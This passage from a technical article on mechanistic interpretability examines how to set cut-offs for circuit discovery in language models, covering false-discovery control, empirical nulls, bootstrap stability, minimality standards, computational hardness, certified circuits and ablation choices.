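One remedy is to control the family-wise error rate. *Efficient and powerful familywise error control in genome-wide association studies* (2016), which deals with the same problem for genetic markers, defines this as the probability of at least one false positive. The simplest way to keep it below 5% is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests. Each edge in GPT-2 small would then need a p-value below about 0.0000015. If the scores follow a normal distribution, an edge's score would have to be about 4.7 standard errors above the null value instead of 1.6, so many edges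 with real but modest effects would fail the test.

A more lenient approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the edges kept. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $k$-th with $kq/m$, where $q$ is the false discovery rate the researcher will accept. It finds the largest $k$ for which the p-value is at most $kq/m$, and keeps the first $k$ edges. Here is an example with ten edges and $q = 0.05$.

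| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.024 | 0.041 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Limit | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.035 | 0.040 | 0.045 | 0.050 |

The fifth p-value is the last one within its limit, so the procedure keeps five edges. These include the third, even though its p-value is above its limit. Testing each edge at 5% without a correction would keep six, and Bonferroni would keep two.

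The procedure's guarantee holds if the tests are independent or depend on one another in certain ways. Tests on edges that share a component are not independent, so the true error rate could differ from 5%. The choice of null hypothesis usually matters more than this dependence.

### Nearly half the pairs, or one in 27

Richard Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measured how well each attention head's output lines up with what later heads read from the residual stream. If $W$ is the matrix through which one head writes and $R$ the matrix through which another reads, their coupling is

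$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F \, \lVert W \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The coupling is 0 if the second head can pick up nothing that the first one writes. If the two heads had random orientations, $C^2$ would average $1/d$, where $d$ is the width of the residual stream (768 in GPT-2 small).

Random orientation is therefore an obvious null hypothesis, and Wang derived its exact mean and variance. In models with random, untrained weights, only 2–3% of pairs were more than two standard deviations above or below the mean. In trained GPT-2 small, 47% were at least two standard deviations above it. That would be about 13,400 of the 28,512 candidate connections between heads, counting separately the three ways a head can use what it reads. Even a Bonferroni correction would leave at least 6,700, because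 the median connection that passed was 15 to 18 standard deviations above the mean, depending on the type of connection.

Wang therefore used an empirical null, which comes from the scores themselves. For each type of connection and each distance between layers, the standardised score is

$$z = \frac{C - \text{median}}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}},$$

where MAD is the median distance of the group's couplings from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the scores are normally distributed. With this null and a false discovery rate of 5%, 1,051 connections remained, or 3.7%.

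The two nulls compare pairs against different baselines. Training aligned nearly half of the pairs better than chance would, but far fewer stand out from other trained pairs of the same kind. Under an empirical null, the typical pair counts as unimportant, so the test could never show that most pairs matter. That would be a serious problem in a model like van Breda and Acar's symbolic regression encoder, where the smallest circuit found for sine has 52 of about 117 components.

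The map describes the model's weights, so a strong coupling means that two heads can communicate, not that they do so on a given task, such as completing a sentence about Mary and John. The figure of 1,051 is therefore not the size of any circuit. The map can still help identify heads that matter. Grouping heads by these connections produced a community of 30 that included all five known induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. When Wang fixed the outputs of all 30 at their averages, GPT-2 small lost 94.7% of its ability to copy repeated text, compared with a median of 1.9% for matched random sets. Fixing only the five induction heads removed 60.8%. The other 25 have almost no effect individually, so ranking heads by individual effect would probably have missed them, although copying may not need all of them.

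### Comparing edges with random ones

Another possible null for a circuit that performs a task is the effect of an edge that does not belong in it. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) built an early test of this kind in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They added a random path from input to output to an existing circuit, removed one of the new edges and measured how much the circuit's performance changed. They did this 10,000 times for the two GPT-2 circuits to get a distribution of effects for edges they assumed to be irrelevant. They then removed the circuit's own edges one at a time, and counted an edge as unnecessary if its effect was significantly below the 90th percentile of the random edges' effects.

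The null hypothesis here is that the edge matters, so edges stay in the circuit when the evidence is unclear. The Bonferroni correction, which Shi and colleagues also applied, therefore makes the circuit larger, though it makes little difference in this case. If we test all 1,041 edges of Conmy and colleagues' version of the indirect-object circuit, an edge counts as unnecessary when its effect exceeds those of fewer than about 8,880 of the 10,000 random edges. Without the correction, the figure would be about 8,950. The cut-off depends almost entirely on the 90th percentile, which the researchers had to choose. The test replaces a threshold on effects with one on percentiles, although Shi and colleagues present it as a principled way to set a threshold like ACDC's.

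The percentile is easier to interpret, and the test found excess edges. Both the indirect-object circuit and the later-year circuit failed it, although researchers had worked them out by hand. Shi and colleagues then removed edges from each, starting with the least important. They could remove about half of the later-year circuit's edges without reducing faithfulness, and about 20% of the indirect-object circuit's edges with little effect. Circuits worked out by hand can therefore be too large, as can those found by automatic rankings.

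A third circuit, which completes a Python function's documentation in a small model, passed the test even though some of its edges could also be removed. The random edges in that model had almost zero effect, so an edge with a negligible effect could still have a larger effect than 90% of them.

Shi and colleagues also compared whole circuits with random ones. The indirect-object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. However, a random circuit of that size can fail because it lacks a single essential edge. The result is therefore evidence that the indirect-object circuit contains the right edges, but it is almost no help in judging how many unnecessary ones it contains.

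A more recent method combines a statistical test with a performance target. The abstract of *Global Information Thresholding for Sufficient and Necessary Circuits* (CVPR 2026) describes a single threshold for all edges and a null-hypothesis test that controls family-wise errors. A summary on PaperNotes describes a different rule and doesn't mention the test. According to this summary, the method scores edges with integrated gradients and uses binary search to find the smallest circuit that retains a target share of the model's behaviour, such as 95%. It then adds some edges from just below the threshold, in case noise pushed them there, and repairs broken paths.

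On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, this gave a circuit of about 750 edges. Its loss on the correct answer was 0.76 higher than the full model's, compared with 2.72 higher for a 75-edge circuit and 1.14 for a 1,500-edge one. So performance gets worse somewhere between 750 and 1,500 edges, and when that happens binary search can miss a smaller circuit that passes. The summary also reports that moving the target between 90% and 99% changed the circuit performance ratio (CPR) by only 0.012. That is weak support for any particular target, because CPR is an area over many circuit sizes. If the summary is right, the cut-off is in practice a faithfulness target, here 95%, which the researcher still has to choose.

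### More data can make the circuit larger

The result of a test of whether an effect is zero also depends on the number of prompts. The standard error of an average falls with the square root of that number, so with enough prompts, any effect that is not exactly zero becomes significant.

Suppose 20 of GPT-2 small's edges each add 0.2 to the logit difference, 100 add 0.01, 500 add 0.001 and the rest add nothing. Suppose also that each edge's effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.05. A test with the Bonferroni correction would select about 20 edges using 10 prompts, about 115 using 1,000 and about 595 using 100,000. The circuit would become about 30 times as large only because the test used more prompts. If the effects add up, the 480 edges gained by going from 1,000 to 100,000 prompts contribute only about 0.5 of the total 5.5 logits.

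Measurements on a real model suggest that this could happen with far fewer prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, patched every edge of GPT-2 small separately on each prompt. An edge's score often had a standard deviation of about half its mean. Over 100 prompts, the average score would then be 20 standard errors from zero, which would easily pass a Bonferroni-corrected test, however small the effect. With edge attribution patching (EAP), the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. Even if it were twice the mean, the average over 100 prompts would be five standard errors from zero. A test against zero would therefore exclude few edges with this much variation, even those with negligible effects.

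Researchers can instead test whether an effect exceeds some minimum, such as 0.01 logits, by keeping an edge only if its whole confidence interval is above that value. The bootstrap filter that Nikankin and colleagues used to drop unreliable edges also compared an interval with a fixed threshold. With a minimum effect, more data makes the selection more accurate instead of steadily increasing the circuit's size. The test separates edges that clearly exceed the minimum from those that may have done so by chance, but researchers still have to choose the minimum, which is itself a cut-off.

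### Would another sample give the same circuit?

Even if the average effects are clearly above zero, there may be too little data to rank the edges correctly. Méloux and colleagues tested this by bootstrapping, which means drawing new sets of prompts from the original set with replacement. They repeated the whole circuit search on 100 such sets for each of three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The average overlap between two circuits was 0.561, which for two circuits of 100 edges means sharing about 72.

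Newly generated prompts gave an overlap of 0.790, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.799. Oddly, resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than rewriting them did. This may be partly because a bootstrap sample contains, on average, only about 63% of the distinct prompts in the original set, so each search had less information.

Changing the method had larger effects. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues compared seven combinations of scoring method, replacement value and averaging rule. For each task, they used the most typical of the seven circuits as a reference. The lowest overlap with that reference was 0.086 on the later-year task and 0.071 on the indirect-object task.

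The low overlaps are less striking because these circuits are very small. The overlap of 0.086 came from circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared three, and their difference in size alone would have limited it to 0.357. The overlap of 0.071 came from circuits of nine and six edges that shared one. The indirect-object circuits also gave a different answer from the full model on 69% to 82% of prompts, so most of this disagreement is between circuits that do not work. On the later-year task, though, six of the seven circuits had error rates of only about 20%, and some pairs still shared few edges. At least on that task, the choice of settings clearly affects which edges a researcher would report.

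Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples exceeds 0.8. This is a useful check of whether a list of edges can be reproduced, but it would be a poor way to set a cut-off, because large circuits can exceed 0.8 by chance. Two random circuits that each contain 90% of a model's edges overlap by about 82%. Methods that aim directly for stability need the same caution, because they can select a component every time even if it is unnecessary. One example is *Certified Circuits* (2026), which reruns a circuit search on random subsets of the data and guarantees that the result is stable.

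Some of the instability comes from the scores and not from the data. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose a correction to EAP-IG, the method that averages gradients over blends of two prompts. Let $a^k$ be the value an edge carries at step $k$ of $K$ steps from one prompt to the other, and let $g^k$ be the gradient of the performance measure with respect to that value. The two scores are

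$$\text{EAP-IG:}\quad \frac{a^K - a^0}{K} \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k, \qquad \text{conductance:}\quad \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k \left(a^{k+1} - a^k\right).$$

EAP-IG weights every step equally, whereas conductance weights each step by how much the edge's value changes during it. Suppose an edge adds three times its value to the logit difference until the value reaches 1, and nothing more after that. The value rises from 0 to 1 in the first tenth of the path and then slowly to 2. The edge's true effect is 3. The gradient is 3 for the first tenth of the path and 0 afterwards, so with many steps it averages 0.3, and EAP-IG gives a score of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. EAP-IG would therefore rank this edge below one with a steady effect of 1, while conductance gives the two edges their correct scores of 3 and 1.

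Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always ranks edges in the order of their patching effects when the edges' contributions add together, and that EAP-IG does not always do so. The theorem does not cover edges that cancel, replace or otherwise depend on one another. In experiments on four GPT-2 and Pythia models, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. The circuits overlapped about as much with conductance as with EAP-IG, and often more, while faithfulness was similar. Conductance therefore makes a cut-off somewhat more repeatable, but it does not determine where the cut-off should be.

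### How many prompts a ranking needs

For DLA, there is a mathematical answer to when a sample gives the right shortlist. Li, Khargonekar and Shen prove it in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. They score a head by how much its direct contribution to the difference between two answers changes from one type of prompt to another. Suppose a researcher measures this on $n$ independent pairs of prompts for $H$ heads. Let $\nu$ describe how widely a head's score varies between pairs (for a normal distribution, it is the standard deviation). Then, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every head's average is within

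$$\eta = \nu \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln(2H/\delta)}{n}}$$

of its true value. If the true absolute scores of the heads ranked $m$ and $m+1$ differ by more than $2\eta$, the sample gives exactly the right top $m$. The reason is that each head's score can be off by at most $\eta$, so two heads that far apart cannot swap places.

Pythia-410M, the model they studied, has 384 heads. For 95% confidence and an illustrative $\nu$ of 0.5 logits, the theorem requires the following numbers of prompt pairs.

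| Gap between ranks $m$ and $m+1$ | Prompt pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 logits | 78 |
| 0.1 logits | About 1,930 |
| 0.01 logits | About 193,000 |

Small gaps between scores increase the data needed much more than large numbers of heads do. Ranking 32,491 items instead of 384 would require only about 46% more data, because the requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of items, but halving the gap quadruples the data needed. In a long tail of nearly equal scores, a researcher can't realistically recover the exact list, which is a good reason to place the cut-off at a large gap where one exists.

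The theorem gives a sufficient number of prompts, so fewer may be enough in practice. It also requires the prompts to be independent. In three of the four arrangements that Li, Khargonekar and Shen tested, the design allows only one prompt for each condition. Running that prompt 48 times gives the same scores and no information about other prompts.

Recovering the right DLA list also doesn't mean recovering the right circuit, because even with unlimited data, erasure and indirect effects would make the ranking of heads inaccurate. The theorem takes $m$ as given, too, so a researcher can use it to check whether the top 20 heads are reproducible, but not whether the circuit needs 20.

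### One average, several circuits

All of these calculations assume that there is one average worth estimating. Wu and colleagues found reason to doubt this when they scored edges separately for 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts written in several templates. In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but had almost nothing in common across groups. Circuits also depended on the template in the other tasks they examined and in Pythia-160M.

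Averaging over prompt templates that use different circuits can produce a circuit that is too large for any of them. Suppose the model uses 100 edges for one template and a different 100 for another, each with an effect of 0.1 logits. Over an equal mix, all 200 edges have an average effect of 0.05 logits, so with enough prompts a significance test would keep them all, although each prompt uses only 100. A fixed limit of 100 edges would be worse, because it could keep some edges from each circuit and leave neither working.

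Whether 200 edges are too many depends on what the circuit is meant to explain. A circuit that covers both templates needs all 200, but that is twice as many as needed to explain how the model handles a particular sentence. Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can phrase a task in unlimited ways. Méloux and colleagues found high overlap after paraphrasing, which suggests that not every rewording has such a large effect, but they did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts that Wu and colleagues' example comes from. A researcher can check whether the circuit depends on the template by running the test on each template separately before pooling the prompts. An edge that passes on the pooled prompts but on only one of the templates belongs to that template's circuit, however small its p-value.

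## Can the smallest sufficient circuit be found, and is there only one?

Researchers can find small circuits in language models that pass a faithfulness test, but they can't yet prove that any of them is the smallest. Such proofs are sometimes possible for small image classifiers. There is often more than one smallest circuit, because redundant components can replace one another. Most of the evidence below comes from ablation. Direct logit attribution (DLA), which here means the projection, is used only to shortlist heads.

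### Three standards of minimality

Calling a circuit too large implies that a smaller one would be enough, but a circuit can be too large in several ways. Suppose a model has four components, A, B, C and D, which add 4, 3, −3 and 1 to the logit difference, for a total of 5. A circuit counts as faithful if its logit difference is within 1 of the full model's.

| Circuit | Logit difference | Can it lose one member? | Can it lose several at once? | Is there a smaller faithful circuit? |
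|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 5 | Yes, D | Yes, B and C | Yes |
| A, B, C | 4 | No | Yes, B and C | Yes |
| B, D | 4 | No | No | Yes, A |
| A | 4 | No | No | No |

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan call a faithful circuit locally minimal if removing any single member makes it unfaithful, subset-minimal if removing any group of members does, and cardinally minimal if no faithful circuit is smaller. The circuit of A, B and C is only locally minimal, because B and C cancel and so can be removed together but not separately. The circuit of B and D is subset-minimal but not cardinally minimal, because A alone is also faithful.

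Searches such as iterative patching test components one at a time until no single one can be removed, which produces a locally minimal circuit. In van Breda and Acar's encoder, these circuits were usually larger than the ones PATCHES found, so a locally minimal circuit can still contain many unnecessary components.

Niels and Iván, researchers in the MATS training programme, used a similar example to criticise the three criteria that Wang and colleagues proposed for the indirect-object circuit. One component does the task perfectly, a second always outputs −1 and a third always outputs +1. The three together are faithful, complete and minimal by those criteria, and so is the first component alone. The result also depends on how finely the model is divided. If the −1 and +1 components are treated as one, its output is always zero, and it correctly fails the minimality test as unnecessary.

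### The minimality test for the indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues judge each head after removing some of the others. For a head $v$ in the circuit $C$, they look for a set $K$ of other heads that makes

$$\left| F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K) \right|$$

large, where $F$ is the average logit difference with everything outside the named set ablated. Removing other heads first gives backups a chance to show an effect.

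For most heads, $K$ is the rest of the head's own class. To test one of the four S-inhibition heads, for example, they removed the other three, which left a logit difference of 0.43. Removing the tested head as well lowered it to 0.24, a drop of 0.19, or about 5% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56.

Every head scored at least 1%, which Wang and colleagues consider a nontrivial impact. Two backup name movers barely reach that threshold. Removing one of these two lowers the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41 when nearly all the other heads that write names have already been removed. A threshold of 5% would exclude five of the 26 heads, unless some other choice of $K$ gave them higher scores.

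The score also ignores the direction of the change. One of the three name movers passes because removing it after the other two raises the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, which suggests that the circuit does slightly better without it.

The figure of 26 also depends on an earlier threshold. After ablating the name movers, the researchers classed eight heads as backups because they had an effect above 2% and did not belong to another group. They describe this choice as arbitrary and report that the exact selection of backups makes little difference to the circuit's behaviour.

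### How hard the search is

GPT-2 small's 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ possible subsets, too many to test one by one. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that many versions of circuit discovery have no efficient general algorithm, under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP. This holds even for plain feed-forward networks, which are simpler than transformers, and many versions remain intractable even when an approximate answer is enough.

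An older result about input features helps explain why the smallest circuit is hard to find. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) considers the smallest set of input features that guarantees a classifier's answer, whatever values the other features take. For a perceptron, which only adds up weighted inputs, the problem is easily solved by ranking the features by importance and checking whether the top $k$ are enough. For a network with several layers, the problem is complete for $\Sigma_2^p$, a class that most theorists believe is harder than NP. One has to search over sets of features and, for each set, check every combination of values for the other features. Similarly, ranking a circuit's components is reliable when their contributions simply add up but not when they interact.

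Worst-case hardness results show that no efficient method finds the smallest circuit in every network, but the smallest indirect-object circuit may still be easy to find. Without an efficient general method, researchers use heuristics such as PATCHES and Edge Pruning, which can only give upper bounds on the smallest size. Oskin makes the same point about the eight-component sets.

### Circuits with guarantees

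Showing that a circuit is not too large also requires a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. Hadad, Katz and Bassan provide such a bound for small image classifiers, along with stronger guarantees of faithfulness.

An ordinary faithfulness test compares the circuit with the model on a sample of inputs. The first guarantee covers every input within a small distance of the sampled ones, and says that the two outputs never differ by more than a tolerance $\delta$. To check this, a copy of the circuit is joined to the full network so that both receive the same input. A verification program then either proves that the outputs stay within $\delta$ of each other for every input in the region, or fails to prove it. The second guarantee concerns ablation. The circuit's output must stay within $\delta$ of the model's for all the values that the removed components could take on inputs in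 the region, not only when they are set to zero or to an average.

The table compares two searches for the first guarantee. One tests sampled inputs, and the other requires a certificate at each step. The components are neurons for the handwritten digits and convolutional filters for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Average size, sampled search | Sampled circuits that were robust | Average size, certified search | Time, certified search |
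|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The certified circuits were 2% to 26% larger than the sampled ones, which suggests that some components look unnecessary on a sample but matter for nearby inputs. The sampled searches took less than a second on average. Certifying the ablation instead made little difference to size, and on the digits it gave slightly smaller circuits than ordinary zero or mean ablation.

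The guarantees about size depend on whether the test is monotone, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Under a monotone test, if a group of components can be removed from a circuit while keeping it faithful, so can any one of them alone. Going through the components once and removing each one the circuit doesn't need to stay faithful therefore gives a subset-minimal circuit. Hadad, Katz and Bassan prove that requiring both certificates makes the test monotone, as long as the ablation values cover every value the inputs can produce, in any combination.

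The lower bound on circuit size comes from blocking sets, which are groups of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. An indispensable component is a blocking set by itself, and two heads that can replace each other form a blocking set of two. Suppose a search has found the blocking sets {P}, {Q, R} and {R, S}. The smallest group that includes a component from each is {P, R}, so every faithful circuit has at least two components. If {P, R} passes the faithfulness test, it is a smallest circuit. If it fails, there are more blocking sets to find, and these may raise the bound.

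In the experiments, the search covered blocking sets of up to three components. No certified circuit was smaller than its bound. Some circuits from the one-pass search matched the bound exactly, which proves that no smaller circuit would pass the same test.

Search methods with stronger guarantees take longer. On GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges, binary search would need roughly 15 tests, a single pass roughly 32,000, and repeated passes up to a billion, because the number of tests grows with the logarithm of the model's size for binary search, in proportion to size for a single pass, and with the square of size for repeated passes. In the experiments, binary search finished first but gave the largest circuits, while the blocking-set search was slowest and gradually approached the smallest possible size.

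This approach doesn't yet work for large language models, because current verification programs can't handle them. Replacing the certificates with an ordinary faithfulness test would be much faster, but it would invalidate the lower bound, because such tests are usually not monotone. In the four-component example, removing any one of A, B or C from the full model breaks faithfulness, so each looks like a blocking set. The method would return all three as the smallest circuit, although A alone is enough.

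### A shortlist and then a joint search

For language models, a practical compromise is to discard most components using a ranking that takes little compute, then choose among the rest by intervening on groups of them. Li, Khargonekar and Shen tried this on Pythia-410M. Their prompts contain 200 symbols, each B or C, followed by 50 As, and ask for the answer "various" or "successful", neither of which is correct. They aimed to explain how the logit difference between the two words changes when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150.

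They ranked the model's 384 heads by how much their DLA scores changed between the two counts, and kept the top 192. They then intervened on each of these separately and kept 48. A greedy search then built a set of up to 12 of those heads, at each step adding the head that gave the whole set the best score.

That score is the average of two measures. Let $\Delta$ be the original change in the logit difference and $\Delta_{\text{abl}}$ the change that remains after zeroing the selected heads. Let $\Gamma$ be the shift that results from giving these heads their average outputs from the other count. Then

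$$\text{removal} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{abl}}|}{|\Delta|}, \qquad \text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta - \Gamma|}{|\Delta|}.$$

If the original change is 2 logits and ablation leaves 0.3, removal is 0.85. If patching produces a shift of 1.5, recovery is 0.75. The researchers measured recovery in both directions and averaged the results. They aimed for removal of at least 0.85 and recovery of at least 0.70.

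| Order of the symbols | Heads selected | Removal | Recovery | Removal with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 1 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Cs first | 12 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| Alternating | 3 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.06 |
| Random | About 7 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.07 |

The selected heads matter far more than random ones, but their number varies from 1 to 12 when only the order of the symbols changes. The single head was found with the Bs first, where there was also less to explain, because the original change was only 0.24 logits, compared with 1.7 to 3.2 in the other cases. The thresholds are another arbitrary choice. None of the four sets would have passed with a removal target of 0.92, and all would have passed with 0.65.

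The joint search was only modestly better than ranking heads by DLA sensitivity alone. With the same number of heads, the ranking gave slightly better removal in every case, but its recovery was worse by 0.08 to 0.11 in three cases and by 0.01 in the fourth. Both methods met the two thresholds for the same three orders. Ranking the shortlisted heads by single-component patching gave a slightly lower combined score than either method. DLA probably did well here because interactions between heads were fairly mild. Across 500 sampled sets of heads for each order, the summed DLA scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.92 with the effect of ablating the whole set.

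Greedy search can also miss the best set, because it never drops a head it has added. Li, Khargonekar and Shen prove a bound on how far it can fall short, but the proof requires that adding a head never lowers the score, and it covers a slightly different score from the one they used. The score they used fell with 17% to 31% of the additions they checked. In pools of eight heads, which were small enough to search completely, the greedy sets scored at most 0.043 below the best possible.

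These sets are small partly because the rest of the model keeps working during the test, which makes this test easier to pass than a circuit test. The researchers don't claim that the sets are unique or the smallest.

However, the heads also matter outside the artificial prompts. In another experiment, the model read 16 reports and judged which of two states had more reports supporting it, with 77.2% accuracy. Ablating eight heads chosen only on symbolic yes/no prompts lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. Ablating random heads lowered it by 0.8 points, and ablating heads chosen on the task itself lowered it by 15.2 points.

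A DLA shortlist can still leave out a head that matters. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, identified a head in Qwen3-8B that helps trigger refusals. DLA ranked it 149th of 1,152 heads on 24 pairs of prompts and 292nd on 120 pairs. A shortlist of 192 heads would have included it only on the smaller set, whereas a shortlist of half the heads, the proportion used in Pythia, would have included it on both. Leaving it out might have mattered little by some measures, since swapping its output between prompts changed the effect under study by only about 1%. But removing it weakened the contributions of five of the six later heads that Frank tested.

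### The best replacement for everything else

The size of the smallest circuit also depends on what replaces the components outside it. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways ablation does damage. It deletes information the model needs, and it can also give later components misleading information, which they call spoofing. Only the damage from deletion shows how important the component was.

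Their remedy, optimal ablation, replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage on the task, found by gradient descent. The constant is the same for every input, so it carries no information about any particular input. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the loss from optimal ablation of the median component was 33% of the loss from mean ablation, 18% of that from resample ablation and 11% of that from zero ablation.

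With 1,000 edges, the best circuits found under optimal ablation had a KL divergence from the full model 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resample ablation. A researcher with a fixed target for KL divergence would therefore need fewer edges under optimal ablation.

The type of ablation also affects whether a circuit that researchers worked out by hand looks too large or close to the best for its size. Using methods other than optimal ablation, Li and Janson found circuits with fewer edges than the hand-made indirect-object circuit and a divergence 84% to 85% lower. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size was only 29% better.

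Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal ablation because the hand-made circuits arguably contain the important components. That argument is weaker for the later-year circuit, since Shi and colleagues removed about half of its edges without reducing faithfulness. Optimal ablation also tunes the constants to help the circuit succeed, so it measures the best the circuit could do without the other components' information. This may be better than how the circuit performs in the model's normal range.

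### Several circuits can tie for smallest

Even a perfect search might find more than one smallest circuit. Suppose a behaviour takes ten steps, and each step has its own pair of heads, either of which can carry it out. The smallest faithful circuits have ten heads, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them. Some pairs of these circuits have no heads in common, but all the circuits are the same size, so minimality is no basis for choosing between them.

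Méloux and colleagues trained feed-forward networks on logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to enumerate the valid explanations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that they found multiple circuits that reproduced a network without error, multiple interpretations of a single circuit, and multiple algorithms that matched the same network's internal behaviour. The toy setting may exaggerate the number of valid explanations, because a small logical function has few possible inputs on which a wrong circuit could fail.

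*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work on a larger model, Llama-2 7B, in which several pathways wrote the answer in parallel during step-by-step reasoning. Oskin's sufficient sets were not unique either. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative circuits are common when a model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident. Circuit studies mostly use prompts that the model answers correctly and confidently, so they may underestimate how many alternatives exist.

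Two circuits for the same task aren't necessarily equivalent. In Pythia, edges found for rare words worked almost as well for common ones. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers have to test whether two circuits function the same way, because a difference in their edges could come from redundancy in the model or an error in one of the analyses.

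### Whether to include the backups

Researchers have to choose whether they want a complete circuit, which needs backup components, or only a faithful one, which can omit them. Niels and Iván call requiring backups a design decision that one can argue for or against.

In the indirect-object study, Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit that leaves out the backup heads, the heads that push against the right name, and some of the heads that detect the repeated name. It has 13 heads, half as many as the published circuit, but its logit difference was closer to the full model's, with a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.46. Half of the published circuit is therefore unnecessary if the aim is to reproduce the model's average performance with as few heads as possible.

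The smaller, 13-head circuit poorly predicts what happens when components are removed. The full model still performs well without the name movers because backup heads take over, but the smaller circuit has no backups. Removing only the smaller circuit to disable a behaviour could therefore leave that behaviour largely intact.

However, there is no obvious point at which to stop adding backups, since other heads may respond only when the first backups fail. The 26-head circuit did better than the smaller one when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets to remove, both circuits differed from the full model by similarly large amounts.

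Blocking sets could describe the redundancy without forcing this choice. In the ten-step example, the blocking sets are ten pairs of heads. A faithful circuit needs at least one head from each pair, so the smallest has ten heads and the complete one has 20. The pairs also show which heads can replace each other, which a single list of ten or 20 heads does not.
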